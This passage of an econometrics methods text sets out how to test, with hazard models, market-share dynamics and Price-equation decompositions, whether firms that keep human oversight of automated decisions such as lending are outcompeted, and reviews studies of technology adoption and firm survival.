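The left side keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. When exits are rare, it nearly equals the logarithm of the hazard. For example, at $h = 0.05$, $-\ln(1-h)$ is 0.051.

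| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_t$ | The baseline for year $t$, shared by all firms. It rises in a recession. |
| $A_{i,t-1}$ | The firm's automation degree in the previous year, from 0 to 1. |
| $E_{i,t-1}$ | Its exercised oversight in the previous year. To keep the arithmetic simple, 1 is heavy and 0 is light. |
| $\beta_A$ | The change in the log hazard as automation goes from 0 to 1, for firms with light oversight. |
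| $\beta_E$ | The difference in the log hazard between heavy and light oversight when automation is 0. |
| $\beta_{AE}$ | How much that difference changes as automation goes from 0 to 1. |
| $\gamma Z_{i,t-1}$ | The contribution of other characteristics, such as size, age and credit rating. |

Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives a hazard ratio. Many researchers use logistic regression instead, which gives odds ratios. Hazards of 6% and 4% have a ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 1.53, so the choice hardly matters. Over a longer period, with exit probabilities of 30% and 20%, the ratio of the probabilities is still 1.5 but the odds ratio is 1.71. Readers comparing studies therefore need to know which measure each one reports.

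The Cox model treats time as continuous, so its hazard is a rate at a given moment instead of a probability over a year:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_A A_i(t) + \beta_E E_i(t) + \beta_{AE}A_i(t)E_i(t) + \gamma Z_i(t)\big)$$

If $t$ is the calendar date, the baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ does the same job as $\alpha_t$, and each firm joins the comparison on its entry date. The researcher never has to estimate $h_0(t)$. Whenever a firm exits, the model asks how likely it was that this firm, out of all those still in business, would be the one to go. With $\eta_i$ for the sum inside the brackets and $R$ for the set of firms still in business, that probability is

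$$\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_{j\in R} e^{\eta_j}}$$

and the baseline cancels out. If 40 lenders have heavy oversight, 60 otherwise similar lenders have light oversight, and the hazard ratio is 1.25, the chance that the next exit comes from the heavy group is $(40 \times 1.25)/(40 \times 1.25 + 60)$, or 45%. With no effect it would be 40%. The estimates are the coefficients that make the observed order of exits most probable.

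Business registers usually record only the year a firm closed, which suits the discrete-time model. The Cox model is better for insolvencies, which have exact dates. Both models allow automation and oversight to vary from year to year, which avoids immortal time bias.

The values come from the previous year because firms change their practices as they fail. A lender that dismisses its reviewers a month before closing would otherwise count as a failure under light oversight. One year may be too short a lag for a slow decline, so the analysis is worth repeating with lags of two and three years.

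### Reading the interaction

The coefficient $\beta_E$ is easy to misread as the effect of oversight. It applies only to a firm with an automation degree of zero, which has no machine errors for anyone to catch. At automation degree $A$, the hazard ratio of heavy to light oversight is

$$HR(A) = \exp(\beta_E + \beta_{AE}A)$$

For example, if $\beta_E = 0.30$ and $\beta_{AE} = -0.60$, the ratio is 1.27 for a lender that automates 10% of its decisions, 1.00 at 50% and 0.79 at 90%. Someone who read only $\beta_E$ would report that oversight raises the hazard by 35%. Subtracting the industry's average automation from $A$ before fitting the model avoids this mistake, because $\beta_E$ then applies to a firm with average automation. It is still best to report the ratio at several levels of automation, each with its own confidence interval.

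A negative interaction like this one means that oversight helps more as firms automate, which would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. A positive interaction would fit Hendrycks's scenario.

The ratio of the hazard under heavy oversight to the hazard under light oversight can rise with automation even as the difference between the two hazards shrinks. Suppose that among lenders with little automation, 10% of those with light oversight and 12% of those with heavy oversight exit each year, a ratio of 1.2. Among highly automated lenders, the hazards are 4% and 5.2%, a ratio of 1.3. The interaction is positive, but the difference falls from 2 exits per 100 lenders a year in the less automated group to 1.2 in the highly automated one. Lenders with heavy oversight therefore disappear more slowly, relative to those with light oversight, in the highly automated group. The threshold of 1.25 proposed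 earlier was based on 8% of firms with light oversight exiting each year, and an industry with a much lower hazard would need a higher threshold.

### Closure and acquisition as competing risks

Closure, bankruptcy and absorption are competing risks because whichever happens first prevents the others. For example, a firm that a rival buys this year can't close next year. Researchers usually fit the hazard model separately for each type of exit. In the model for closure, an acquired firm stays in the data until the sale and then counts as censored. This gives a cause-specific hazard ratio, which compares closure rates among firms that are still independent.

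To find what share of the original firms close, the researcher has to combine the models. If $h_{kt}$ is the hazard of exit type $k$ in year $t$ and $S_{t-1}$ is the share of firms still independent at the start of that year, the share that has exited in way $k$ by year $T$ is

$$F_k(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_{t-1}\,h_{kt}$$

The cumulative incidence of closure is the share of organizations that have closed by a given time. If highly automated lenders and other lenders both have a closure hazard of 5% a year, the cause-specific hazard ratio for closure is 1. But suppose rivals also buy 15% of the highly automated lenders each year and only 2% of the others. After five years, 16.8% of the highly automated lenders have closed, compared with 21.7% of the others, because rivals bought many of the highly automated lenders before they could close. The Fine–Gray model, which estimates effects on the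 cumulative incidence directly, would give a ratio of about 0.75.

The cause-specific ratio is better for judging whether automation makes an independent firm more likely to fail, and the cumulative incidence is better for judging how many such firms end in failure. Neither shows what would have happened to the acquired firms if nobody had bought them. If buyers mostly buy firms that are close to bankruptcy, a group with many acquisitions will look healthier than it is. Counting acquisitions of distressed firms together with bankruptcies, and acquisitions of healthy firms separately, reduces this error.

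### Letting the effect change from year to year

The basic models assume that the hazard ratio is constant, but it may change over time. Agarwal (1998) found that the level of technological activity changes the shape of the hazard function, and concluded that this activity may have a complex relation to a small firm's age and survival. The simplest way to check whether the hazard ratio is constant is to estimate a separate coefficient for oversight in each year.

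Because calendar time is a poor stand-in for AI capability, testing the capability trend takes several industries. With $C_{jt}$ for AI's capability relative to staff in industry $j$ and year $t$, the oversight term becomes

$$(a_j + a_t + b\,C_{jt})\,E_{i,t-1}$$

where $a_j$ allows oversight to matter more in some industries than others and $a_t$ absorbs changes that affect all industries alike. The baseline also needs to vary by industry and year. If the ratio of heavy to light oversight rises from 0.90 to 1.15 in lending but only from 0.95 to 1.05 in insurance, the log ratio has risen by about 0.15 more in lending. If $C$ also rose by 0.5 more in lending, then $b$ is about 0.29, and the penalty on oversight grows as AI improves.

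The ratio can also change over time when nothing about oversight has changed. Suppose half the lenders in each group are robust and half are fragile, but nobody recorded which are which. Under light oversight their yearly hazards are 2% and 20%, and heavy oversight doubles both. In the first year the group averages are 11% and 22%, a ratio of 2. By the fifth year most of the fragile lenders with heavy oversight have failed, the averages are 7.5% and 8.8%, and the ratio has fallen to 1.16. A researcher could easily conclude that heavy oversight had become less harmful. Comparing successive cohorts at the same time since entry avoids most of this error, provided that each cohort starts with a similar mix of firms.

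### Plants with more technology failed less often

No known study has estimated the full model, because none has measured oversight. Existing research on technology and failure can inform only $\beta_A$, and its estimates average over whatever levels of oversight the firms had.

*The role of technology use in the survival and growth of manufacturing plants* (Doms, Dunne and Roberts, 1995) is one of the most cited studies and uses data on American plants. *Trade, Technology, and Plant Performance* (Jensen and Musick, 1996) describes a 1994 version of it. The study used one equation for whether a plant failed and another for employment growth among surviving plants, so the growth estimate accounted for the absence of failed plants. It measured technology by counting the advanced technologies each plant used. Plants that used more of them were more likely to survive, and the survivors among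 them added jobs faster.

Jensen and Musick studied a similar sample of about 10,000 plants in five industries, including machinery, electronics and transport equipment. They counted a plant as high-tech if it used more technologies than the median plant of its size, which meant more than one for the smallest plants and more than eight for the largest. Between 1987 and 1992, 29% of low-tech plants that didn't export failed. After controls for size and industry, the failure rate was 7.9 percentage points lower for high-tech plants that didn't export, 9.1 points lower for low-tech exporters and 12.3 points lower for high-tech exporters.

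Failure rates of 29% and about 21% over the same period correspond to a hazard ratio of roughly 0.7, a large difference. But Jensen and Musick say their results can't establish causality. They cite research in which plants with advanced technologies were more productive, but increases in technology use weren't correlated with increases in productivity. This suggests that good plants were more likely to adopt the technologies in the first place. They also couldn't tell which technologies mattered, because a plant with three programmable machines and a plant with three design programs got the same score.

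The date of adoption may matter as well. Sinha and Noble (2008), in *The adoption of radical manufacturing technologies and firm survival*, used hazard models and compared firms by when they adopted each technology. They estimated a Bass curve, a standard description of how an innovation spreads, which is itself a hazard model of adoption. If $F$ is the share of eventual adopters that have already adopted and $f$ is the rate of new adoption, then

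$$\frac{f}{1-F} = p + qF$$

where $p$ is the tendency to adopt independently and $q$ is the tendency to imitate. New adoptions peak, and the curve reaches its inflection point, when $F = (q-p)/(2q)$, which is slightly below one half if imitation dominates. Firms that adopted before that point had significantly lower mortality.

Applied to the claim about competition, this would suggest that automating early protects a firm. But early adopters may also have had more cash or better engineers, and a manager can confidently identify the inflection point only after it has passed. The technologies were also used in manufacturing, where a faulty part is easier to notice than a wrongly refused loan.

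### Exposure that may be mostly capital

*Restructuring and layoffs in the industry 4.0 era* (Lamperti, Lavoratori and Castellani, 2025) studied more recent technologies: advanced robots, 3D printing and networks of connected sensors. Its sample covers 1,888 manufacturing firms in 19 European countries between 2013 and 2020, with 728 restructuring events taken from a European monitor that collects news reports of large job losses. Of these events, 545 were downsizings, 58 were moves abroad and only 125 were closures, most of which involved just part of a firm.

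Lamperti and colleagues estimated a model in two stages. The first compared firms that restructured with similar firms that didn't, and the second compared the types of restructuring. Firms with greater exposure to the technologies were less likely to restructure. When they did, they were less likely to close and more likely to downsize. The researchers pooled the events without following firms over time, so these are not hazard estimates. They also dropped firms that had merged or been taken over, so the results can't separate survival from acquisition.

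The main difficulty is the measure of exposure. Data on which firms had bought the technologies were scarce, so Lamperti and colleagues multiplied two logarithms:

$$\text{exposure} = \ln(\text{industry's imports of the technologies}) \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{firm's tangible assets}}{\text{employees}}\right)$$

Two firms in the same industry, country and year therefore differ in exposure only because one has more capital (buildings and equipment) per worker. The correlation between exposure and capital per worker is 0.89. A firm with expensive old furnaces and no robots would score as highly exposed.

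Lamperti and colleagues control for both components of exposure, which makes exposure an interaction term that is hard to interpret alone. They report that a 10% increase in exposure is associated with a 0.07 percentage point lower probability of closure. They appear to have calculated this as if exposure were a single logarithm. The index averages about 72, so a 10% increase is about 7 units, and their estimate of −0.007 per unit would imply a fall of about 5 percentage points. But exposure can't rise while both components stay fixed, so neither figure describes a change that could happen to a firm.

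A rough calculation from the reported marginal effects suggests that closure, given restructuring, is less likely in firms with more capital per worker and more likely in industries with greater adoption. At the average level of industry adoption, each extra unit of log capital per worker changes the probability of closure by $0.101 - 0.007 \times 20.3$, or about −4 percentage points. At the average level of capital per worker, each extra unit of log industry imports, the measure of adoption, changes it by $0.098 - 0.007 \times 3.6$, or about +7 points.

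This pattern could still reflect technology if capital-intensive firms were the only ones that bought it and they took business from the rest. It could also reflect the cost of abandoning specialized equipment, which Lamperti and colleagues give as a reason why firms avoid closure. Capital also doesn't protect every kind of firm. In *New-Firm Survival and the Technological Regime*, Audretsch followed more than 11,000 American firms founded in 1976 and found lower survival in industries with a high ratio of capital to labour. Without data on technology purchases, it is hard to say how much of the European result concerns automation.

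### Predicting distress without explaining it

A bank needs to predict which borrowers are in danger, but it may not care why. In *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025) tested whether signs of AI adoption help predict distress. They used 33,097 yearly records of Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2023, of which 1,041 were for distressed companies. A company counted as distressed if the stock market regulator had given it a special warning status, usually after two years of losses, so a distressed company had not necessarily exited.

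Rech and colleagues measured AI adoption by counting mentions of 72 AI-related terms in annual reports and by counting AI patents. They trained six types of statistical model on earlier years, with and without these measures, and tested them on 2023. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random distressed company as riskier than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the AI measures raised every model's average score by 0.005 to 0.019. But in a separate comparison across the training periods, the gains were at most about 0.007, and one model, a neural network, did slightly worse.

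Adding the AI measures helped only slightly in practice. With them, a random forest model identified an average of 37.9 of the 51 distressed companies in 2023, up from 35.6 without them, and raised about 550 false alarms. Most of the model's predictive power came from ordinary financial ratios.

These results don't show that AI protects companies from distress. Rech and colleagues acknowledge that healthier companies may be better able to afford the investments that go with AI. Also, more AI terms in the whole annual report lowered the predicted risk, but more in the section where managers discuss results raised it when the model was trained on the two most recent years. It seems unlikely that the effect of AI itself would reverse depending on where a company's report mentions it.

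A variable can predict failure well without causing it. If lenders short of cash cancel their AI subscriptions, cancellation will be a useful warning to creditors, but paying the subscription wouldn't save the lender. Conversely, if every lender in an industry has equally weak oversight, oversight can't help predict which of them will fail, even if weak oversight is why many do. Researchers testing the claim about competition should therefore not choose variables by how much they improve a forecast.

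### Early losses and later gains

When a firm adopts new technology, its productivity often dips while it reorganizes, then rises above its old level. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for it among American manufacturers, using a 2021 survey of plants and a panel of about 55,000 firms, both from the Census Bureau.

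In the 2021 survey, plants with AI use one standard deviation above the average were 1.33% less productive, after controls for other technology, management and capital. Changes within the same firms between 2012 and 2017 also show a loss, of about 2%. McElheran and colleagues also used an instrument, a source of variation that should shift AI use without affecting performance in any other way. They used whether managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, and estimated a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies to marginal adopters, about 3% of the plants in the analysis, so it is a poor guide to the effect on a typical user.

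AI use also led to more unfinished goods in stock, more industrial robots and fewer workers, as one would expect in a factory that is being reorganized. But by 2021, firms that had used AI in 2017 and were still in the data had grown faster in employment, sales and output per worker. This comparison leaves out firms that adopted AI and then failed during the dip. McElheran and colleagues didn't know the year each firm adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they couldn't tell when the losses turn into gains.

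If the dip also raises the risk of failure, a study's result can depend on how long it runs. Suppose non-adopters have an 8% hazard of failure each year, while adopters have an 11% hazard in each of the first two years after adoption and 5% in each year after that.

| Years since adoption that the study covers | Hazard of adopters | Hazard of non-adopters | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 11.0% | 8.0% | 1.38 |
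| 1–6 | 7.3% | 8.0% | 0.92 |
| 3–6 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.63 |

A two-year study would find that automation threatens survival, while a six-year study would find that it helps slightly. A study that began with established users would find a large benefit because it missed the early failures. Researchers can avoid these problems by estimating a separate effect for each year since adoption. This matters especially while a technology is spreading quickly, because most adopters in the data are in their first years of use.

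For oversight, short follow-up could bias the results in the opposite direction, favouring firms that gave up their human checks. A lender that dismisses its reviewers saves their salaries at once, but the faulty loans they would have stopped may take years to default. The firms that gave up their checks may also be the ones that look worst because they have just automated.

Older plants that adopted AI also gave up some of their established management practices, especially reviews of performance figures by ordinary workers. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the productivity loss at these plants to the abandoned practices. The reviews checked production, not AI, so they don't count as oversight in the sense used here. Still, they show how, in a study that records only technology use, harm that came from people ceasing to check can be mistaken for harm from the technology.

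### How many failures a study needs

As in the equivalence test, precision depends mainly on the number of failures. If a share $p$ of firms is exposed to something, such as high automation, and the true hazard ratio is $HR$, the number of failures required is approximately

$$d = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2}{p(1-p)(\ln HR)^2}$$

For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the numerator is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, or about 7.85. An exposed share of 20% is realistic for AI in the recent past. McElheran, Yang and colleagues found that 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021 (*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, 2026). The last column of the table assumes that 8% of firms exit each year, so about 22% have exited after three years.

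| True hazard ratio | Failures needed, 20% exposed | Failures needed, 50% exposed | Firms to follow for three years, 20% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,419 | 2,828 | 20,000 |
| 0.8 | 985 | 631 | 4,450 |
| 0.7 | 386 | 247 | 1,740 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of failures needed, so detecting a ratio of 0.9 takes far more failures than detecting 0.8. Even a ratio of 0.8 would be hard to detect in some existing samples. It requires 985 failures, but Colombo and Delmastro's (2000) study of plant closure in Italy covered only 810 plants. With the 125 closures that Lamperti and colleagues had, and a fifth of firms exposed, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a ratio of about 0.53 or lower.

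These figures assume that exposure is uncorrelated with the other variables in the model. If those variables explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in exposure, the number of failures needed is multiplied by $1/(1-R^2)$. Lamperti and colleagues report a factor of 6.9 for their measure, mainly because it overlaps with capital per worker. A measure based on actual purchases might require far fewer failures for the same precision.

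Poor measurement further raises the number of failures a study needs. For a continuous score with purely random error, a reliability of 0.4 multiplies that number by $1/0.4$, or 2.5, so detecting a ratio of 0.9 would take about 11,000 failures. A crude yes-or-no record can raise it more. Suppose 20% of firms have heavy oversight and the records also list 20% as having it, but the correlation between recorded and true status is only 0.4. Then 52% of the firms listed as having heavy oversight really have it, as do 12% of the others. The multiplier is $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25, and the study would need about 27,600 failures.

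The interaction between automation and oversight takes more data to estimate than any other part of the model. Even if exactly half the firms have heavy oversight and oversight is unrelated to automation, detecting an interaction takes four times as many failures as detecting a main effect of the same size. Detecting an interaction ratio of 0.8 would take about 3,940 failures with perfect measurement. A survey of British finance and insurance businesses might capture about 200 closures a year, so collecting that many would take about twenty years. A researcher will probably have to combine several industries or countries, or else estimate only the average effect of oversight among firms with similar automation.

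## Following market share as well as failure

A hazard model needs hundreds of failures, and most firms that fail are tiny. A large bank can lose customers for twenty years without leaving the business register, and a hazard model would record no exit in any of those years. Every firm has a market share every year, so shares give researchers much more data than exits do and show decline at firms that never fail.

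Market share also shows how much each firm matters to its industry. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) identified 598 robot adopters among 55,390 French manufacturers. They made up about 1% of the firms but 20% of manufacturing employment. A hazard model would normally give each of them the same weight as a workshop with three workers.

### How shares change under selection

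Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how some types in a population become more common while others become rarer. *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (2016) gives a version for market shares:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \frac{s_i}{\tau}\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $s_i$ is the market share of product $i$, $f_i$ is its fitness, $\bar f$ is the average fitness weighted by market share, and $\tau$ is a time constant. In this version, fitness depends on the probability that customers adopt a product and the probability that they scrap it. Applied to lenders, the equation means that a lender gains share if it attracts and keeps borrowers better than average. If borrowers rarely switch, $\tau$ is large and shares change slowly even when one lender is clearly better.

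*Levels of structural change* (2020) applies the same equation to firms and describes fitness as an abstract quantity that denotes a firm's realized growth. Under that definition the equation holds in every industry, whatever happens, so it can't be evidence for anything. Theoretical models often identify fitness with something else, such as productivity. To test the claim about competition, a researcher has to measure oversight separately and then estimate whether it lowers growth:

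$$f_i = a + bE_i + cA_i + u_i$$

where $E_i$ is exercised oversight, $A_i$ is automation degree and $u_i$ is everything else. The claim predicts a negative $b$. If the other influences on growth are unrelated to oversight, selection changes the industry's average oversight at a rate of $b\operatorname{Var}(E)/\tau$, where firms count in proportion to their shares. Selection therefore slows down as firms become more alike, however large the penalty on oversight is.

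The equation also helps to set the smallest effect on market share that matters. Let $p_t$ be the combined share of firms with heavy oversight after $t$ years, and let $g$ be how much more slowly their combined sales grow each year than those of firms with light oversight. Then

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - gt$$

A growth gap of 2.2 percentage points a year reduces the share of sales held by firms with heavy oversight from 50% to about 45% in ten years, which matches the threshold hazard ratio of 1.25. A gap of 9 points reduces their share to about 29%. Losses from failure and from slower growth add up. If failures alone cause a gap of 2.2 points, and the surviving firms with heavy oversight also grow 2 points a year more slowly than surviving rivals, their share falls to about 40%.

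A firm that gains market share isn't always healthy, especially in lending. If a lender dismisses its reviewers and then approves 66% of applications instead of 60%, its lending grows by 10% before any of the extra loans can default. Researchers should therefore also test whether firms that gained share after dropping human oversight later failed more often.

### Splitting a fall in oversight into selection and changes of practice

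The Price equation, also from evolutionary biology, separates between-firm selection from within-firm change. According to *Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019), the replicator equation can be mapped onto it mathematically, and neither equation gives any reason for choosing particular fitness values. If a prime marks the later value of each quantity, the change in an industry's average oversight is

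$$\Delta\bar E = \sum_i (s_i'-s_i)E_i + \sum_i s_i'(E_i'-E_i)$$

The sum containing the changes in market share measures selection between firms, because it holds each firm's oversight at its starting level. The sum containing the changes in oversight measures change within firms. Biologists usually write the selection part as a covariance between a type's trait and its relative growth, $s_i'/s_i$, which gives the same number.

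The table applies the equation to three imaginary lenders.

| | Oversight score, before → after | Market share, before → after | Contribution of selection | Contribution of within-firm change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oversight | 0.8 → 0.6 | 40% → 35% | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Medium oversight | 0.5 → 0.4 | 30% → 30% | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Light oversight | 0.2 → 0.2 | 30% → 35% | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Industry | 0.53 → 0.40 | 100% | −0.03 | −0.10 |

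Average oversight fell by 0.13. Selection accounts for 0.03 of that, and the other 0.10, about three-quarters, came from two lenders reducing their own checks. No lender failed, so these data could not have been used to estimate a hazard model. If the three lenders had kept their original scores and continued to grow at the same relative rates, selection alone would have taken between four and five such periods to lower the average to 0.40.

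This result gives mixed support to the claim about competition. The lender with the heaviest oversight did lose customers, as Kulveit and Hendrycks would predict, but its loss explains little of the overall decline in oversight. The lenders may have cut their checks because they feared losing more customers, in which case competition caused most of the decline without eliminating anyone. They may also have cut them because their software had improved or a manager had tired of reading reports. The Price equation is only arithmetic and can't distinguish these causes, but the timing of the cuts can help. If lenders made them mainly in the year after a less careful rival gained market share at their expense, competitive pressure is the more likely explanation.

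The split between selection and within-firm change depends slightly on which market shares are used as weights. The equation above weights each firm's change in oversight by its later share. With starting shares instead, within-firm change is −0.11, and a third term, for firms whose share and oversight changed together, adds 0.01. Studies that follow different conventions can therefore report different amounts of selection from the same data.

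Random error in the oversight scores shrinks an estimated hazard ratio towards 1, but it doesn't bias either part of the Price equation as long as the errors average zero and are unrelated to changes in market share. It does make both parts less precise, especially when a few firms have most of the sales. If firms that are losing customers exaggerate their oversight, however, both parts will be wrong.

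### Firms that enter and leave

The equation so far covers only firms that are present at both dates. Economists who study productivity often use an extended version with separate terms for entry and exit, and it works equally well for oversight. Let $C$ be the continuing firms, $N$ the new ones and $X$ those that exited:

$$\Delta\bar E = \sum_{C}(s_i'-s_i)(E_i-\bar E) + \sum_{C}s_i'(E_i'-E_i) + \sum_{N}s_i'(E_i'-\bar E) - \sum_{X}s_i(E_i-\bar E)$$

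Subtracting the starting average $\bar E$ makes each term easy to interpret. Exit lowers average oversight only if the firms that leave had more oversight than the starting average, and entry lowers it only if the new firms have less.

Suppose that in a second period the lender that began with heavy oversight, which now has a score of 0.6 and a 35% share, goes bankrupt. A new lender with a score of 0.1 takes 20% of the market. The medium-oversight lender grows from 30% to 35% and the light-oversight lender from 35% to 45%, and neither changes its practices. Average oversight falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Exit contributes −0.07, entry −0.06 and the change in the continuing lenders' shares −0.02. Within-firm change contributes nothing, so selection accounts for the whole decline in this period.

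Average oversight fell by 0.28 over the two periods. Adding the results for each period attributes 0.10 of that fall to change within firms, but a researcher with data from only the first and last dates would attribute just 0.035 to it. The bankrupt lender cut its score from 0.8 to 0.6 before it failed, but comparing only those two dates counts it as having exited with a score of 0.8. Widely spaced surveys can therefore make selection look stronger than it was, and yearly data reduce this error.

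Mergers need separate handling. If a rival had bought the failing lender, the rival's share would have jumped even if no borrower had chosen to switch. To avoid counting the purchase as growth, the researcher can add the two firms' shares together at both dates and report the effect of the acquisition separately.

To relate one firm's growth to its earlier oversight, a researcher also needs a growth rate that can include exits and entrants. A common choice is

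$$g_i = \frac{s_i'-s_i}{(s_i'+s_i)/2}$$

which is −2 for a firm that exits and 2 for a new one. Sales can replace shares in the formula. In the earlier example of 200 lenders, looking only at survivors made light oversight seem better for growth. If each lender counts in proportion to its average sales at the two dates, this measure gives growth of 4.9% for light oversight and 7.7% for heavy, which puts the groups in the right order.

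### Canadian plants that gained and lost customers

Baldwin and Sabourin linked the Canadian technology surveys of 1993 and 1998 to yearly production records for 1993 to 1997. They sorted 23 advanced technologies into three groups, which were software, network communications, and hardware such as robots. They counted a plant as having increased its technology use if it added a group. If a plant already used all three, it had to add more technologies than most similar plants. Their main analysis covers 390 plants.

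Between 1993 and 1997, about 15% of market share in an average industry moved from continuing plants that lost share to continuing plants that gained it. Baldwin and Sabourin split the plants into two halves by how much their share had grown. In 1993, the half that would grow more was 16% less productive than the other half (0.92 against 1.09, relative to the industry average). By 1997, it was 17% more productive (1.06 against 0.91). Baldwin's earlier work found a similar pattern in the 1970s and 1980s, when the two groups started about equally productive and the gainers finished roughly 30% ahead.

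A plant's initial productivity did little to predict whether it would gain market share. Share grew at plants whose productivity was improving. That could mean better plants attracted buyers, but some of the pattern may come from how productivity is measured. Labour productivity is value added per worker, so a plant that happened to receive a large order in 1997 would have both a higher share and more value added per worker that year.

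Plants that increased their use of technology improved their relative productivity by about 0.07 more than other plants, on a scale where the industry average is 1. They also gained about 0.3 percentage points more market share, on top of any gain that came through productivity. That is considerable compared with the sample's average share of about 3%, but both results are significant only at the 10% level. The amount of technology a plant already had in 1993 made no significant difference to either outcome. Plants whose parent firm did research and development throughout gained about half a percentage point more share than plants whose parent never did, and the statistical evidence for this result was much stronger.

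Gains in market share might themselves raise productivity, so Baldwin and Sabourin estimated the equations for productivity and market share jointly. This tripled the estimated link between technology and productivity, to 0.21, and lowered the link with market share from 0.3 to 0.2 points. Both were still significant only at the 10% level.

The other check used a Heckman correction to test for survivorship bias. Baldwin and Sabourin first modeled which of 1,946 plants dropped out, and report that younger plants and those with fewer technologies were more likely to leave the sample. They then corrected the main estimates for this, but didn't print the corrected figures because the correction made no meaningful difference. This is only mildly reassuring because, as they point out, many of the missing plants were still open, and the statisticians just hadn't chosen them for the second survey.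 Those plants resembled the ones in the sample, so combining them with the closed plants could hide a bias that came from closures alone.

### Markets may select only weakly

Even if oversight is expensive, it can't reduce a firm's market share much unless customers respond to the expense. The Canadian results suggest a weak response. Baldwin and Sabourin can explain only 10% to 12% of the variation in share growth, even though their equations include productivity growth, technology, ownership, research and region. They conclude that growth is largely a matter of chance and depends partly on "the whims of consumer demand".

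Plants' market share rankings also changed much less than their productivity rankings. Baldwin and Sabourin divided all continuing plants into quarters on each measure. Of the plants in the top quarter for market share in 1993, 87% were still there in 1997, compared with 59% for productivity. If customers quickly abandoned less productive plants, market share rankings should have changed more.

In the Canadian estimates, an increase of 1 in relative productivity goes with an increase of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in market share. By a rough calculation, if oversight checks lower a plant's relative productivity by 0.05, it should lose about 0.03 percentage points of market share. For a plant with 3% of its market, that is about 1% of its sales, far too little to threaten it.

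The true response could be several times larger. Random error in measured productivity shrinks this coefficient, as it does a hazard ratio, and four years may be too short for customers to react. Canadian factories in the 1990s are also a poor model for online markets, where customers can change supplier in a minute. But anyone who argues that competition will hurt organizations that keep human oversight still needs evidence that buyers in the industry in question notice the difference in price or speed and act on it.

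### What robots did to the rivals of French adopters

Acemoglu and colleagues compared French firms that adopted robots with similar firms in the same industry and area. Between 2010 and 2015, the adopters' value added grew about 20% more and their employment about 11% more. Growing firms may be more likely to buy robots, so the robots did not necessarily cause the difference.

The study then asked what had happened to the adopters' competitors. For each firm, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated how much its sales overlapped with those of robot adopters:

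$$\text{adoption by competitors}_f = \sum_i m_{fi}\sum_{f'\neq f}s_{if'}\,\text{Robot}_{f'}$$

Here $m_{fi}$ is the fraction of firm $f$'s sales in industry $i$, $s_{if'}$ is the share of that industry's sales made by another firm $f'$, and $\text{Robot}_{f'}$ is 1 if that other firm bought robots. Two firms that mainly make car parts can differ on this measure if one also sells plastics, where many competitors have robots, and the other also sells furniture, where few do.

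With firms weighted by employment, a 10 percentage point increase in adoption by competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's employment. Its value added fell by 2.1%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated the effect on industry employment of a 20-point increase in adoption, the average in their sample. The adopters' growth alone would have raised employment by 0.7%, but their rivals' losses lowered it by 3.9%, for a net fall of 3.2%.

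The losses to rivals may be larger than this. The sample includes only firms active from 2010 to 2015, so it leaves out any that closed because competitors had bought robots. The calculation also omits jobs that higher productivity in one industry might create in others.

The French data also provide a real example of a decomposition. The labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, fell by 0.93 percentage points in manufacturing as a whole, but its unweighted average across firms rose by 2.37 points. The difference comes from a covariance term of −3.29 points, which measures whether firms with more of the value added have lower labour shares.

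About 2.7 points of that covariance arose because robot adopters were already large when they reduced their labour shares. Only 0.14 points came from selection, as the adopters then grew larger. The Price equation counts a large firm's change of practice as within-firm change, not selection. Similarly, if the two largest lenders abandoned human oversight, most loan decisions could go unchecked even while a survey that counts every lender equally showed oversight increasing.

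### When one firm's gain is another's loss

Most comparisons of firms assume that one firm's actions don't affect the others. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and competitors interfere with each other all the time. If a firm that automates takes a sale from a rival, it gains one sale and the rival loses one, so the gap between them widens by two.

In the French study, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated a 5.4% gain in jobs at robot adopters when they weighted firms by employment and ignored competitors' adoption. When they accounted for competitors' adoption, the estimate fell to 3.5% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate that weighted all firms equally hardly changed.

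Interference affects survival too. Suppose 200 lenders compete for a fixed number of borrowers, all with heavy oversight and a yearly hazard of 5%. Half of them then dismiss their reviewers and lower their interest rates. Their hazard drops to 4.1%, while the other half's rises to 6.1% because they lose borrowers. The hazard ratio of heavy to light oversight is then 1.5. But if the remaining lenders also dismissed their reviewers, no lender would have a price advantage, and in this example every lender's hazard would return to 5%.

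The figure of 1.5 is correct for testing the claim about competition, because that claim concerns relative disadvantage and lenders with heavy oversight are disappearing faster than their rivals. But it would be badly wrong as a prediction of how many lenders would fail if all of them had to keep their reviewers.

A model can estimate both effects by including the oversight of each firm's rivals, much as Acemoglu and colleagues included rivals' robots. With $R_{im}$ for the average oversight of firm $i$'s rivals in market $m$, weighted by their shares,

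$$\ln h_{im} = \alpha + \beta E_i + \delta R_{im}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ describes the disadvantage of a firm that keeps heavy oversight while its rivals stay as they are. The sum $\beta+\delta$ describes what happens when every firm in the market changes together. In the example, $\beta$ is about 0.41 and $\delta$ about −0.41, so the sum is zero.

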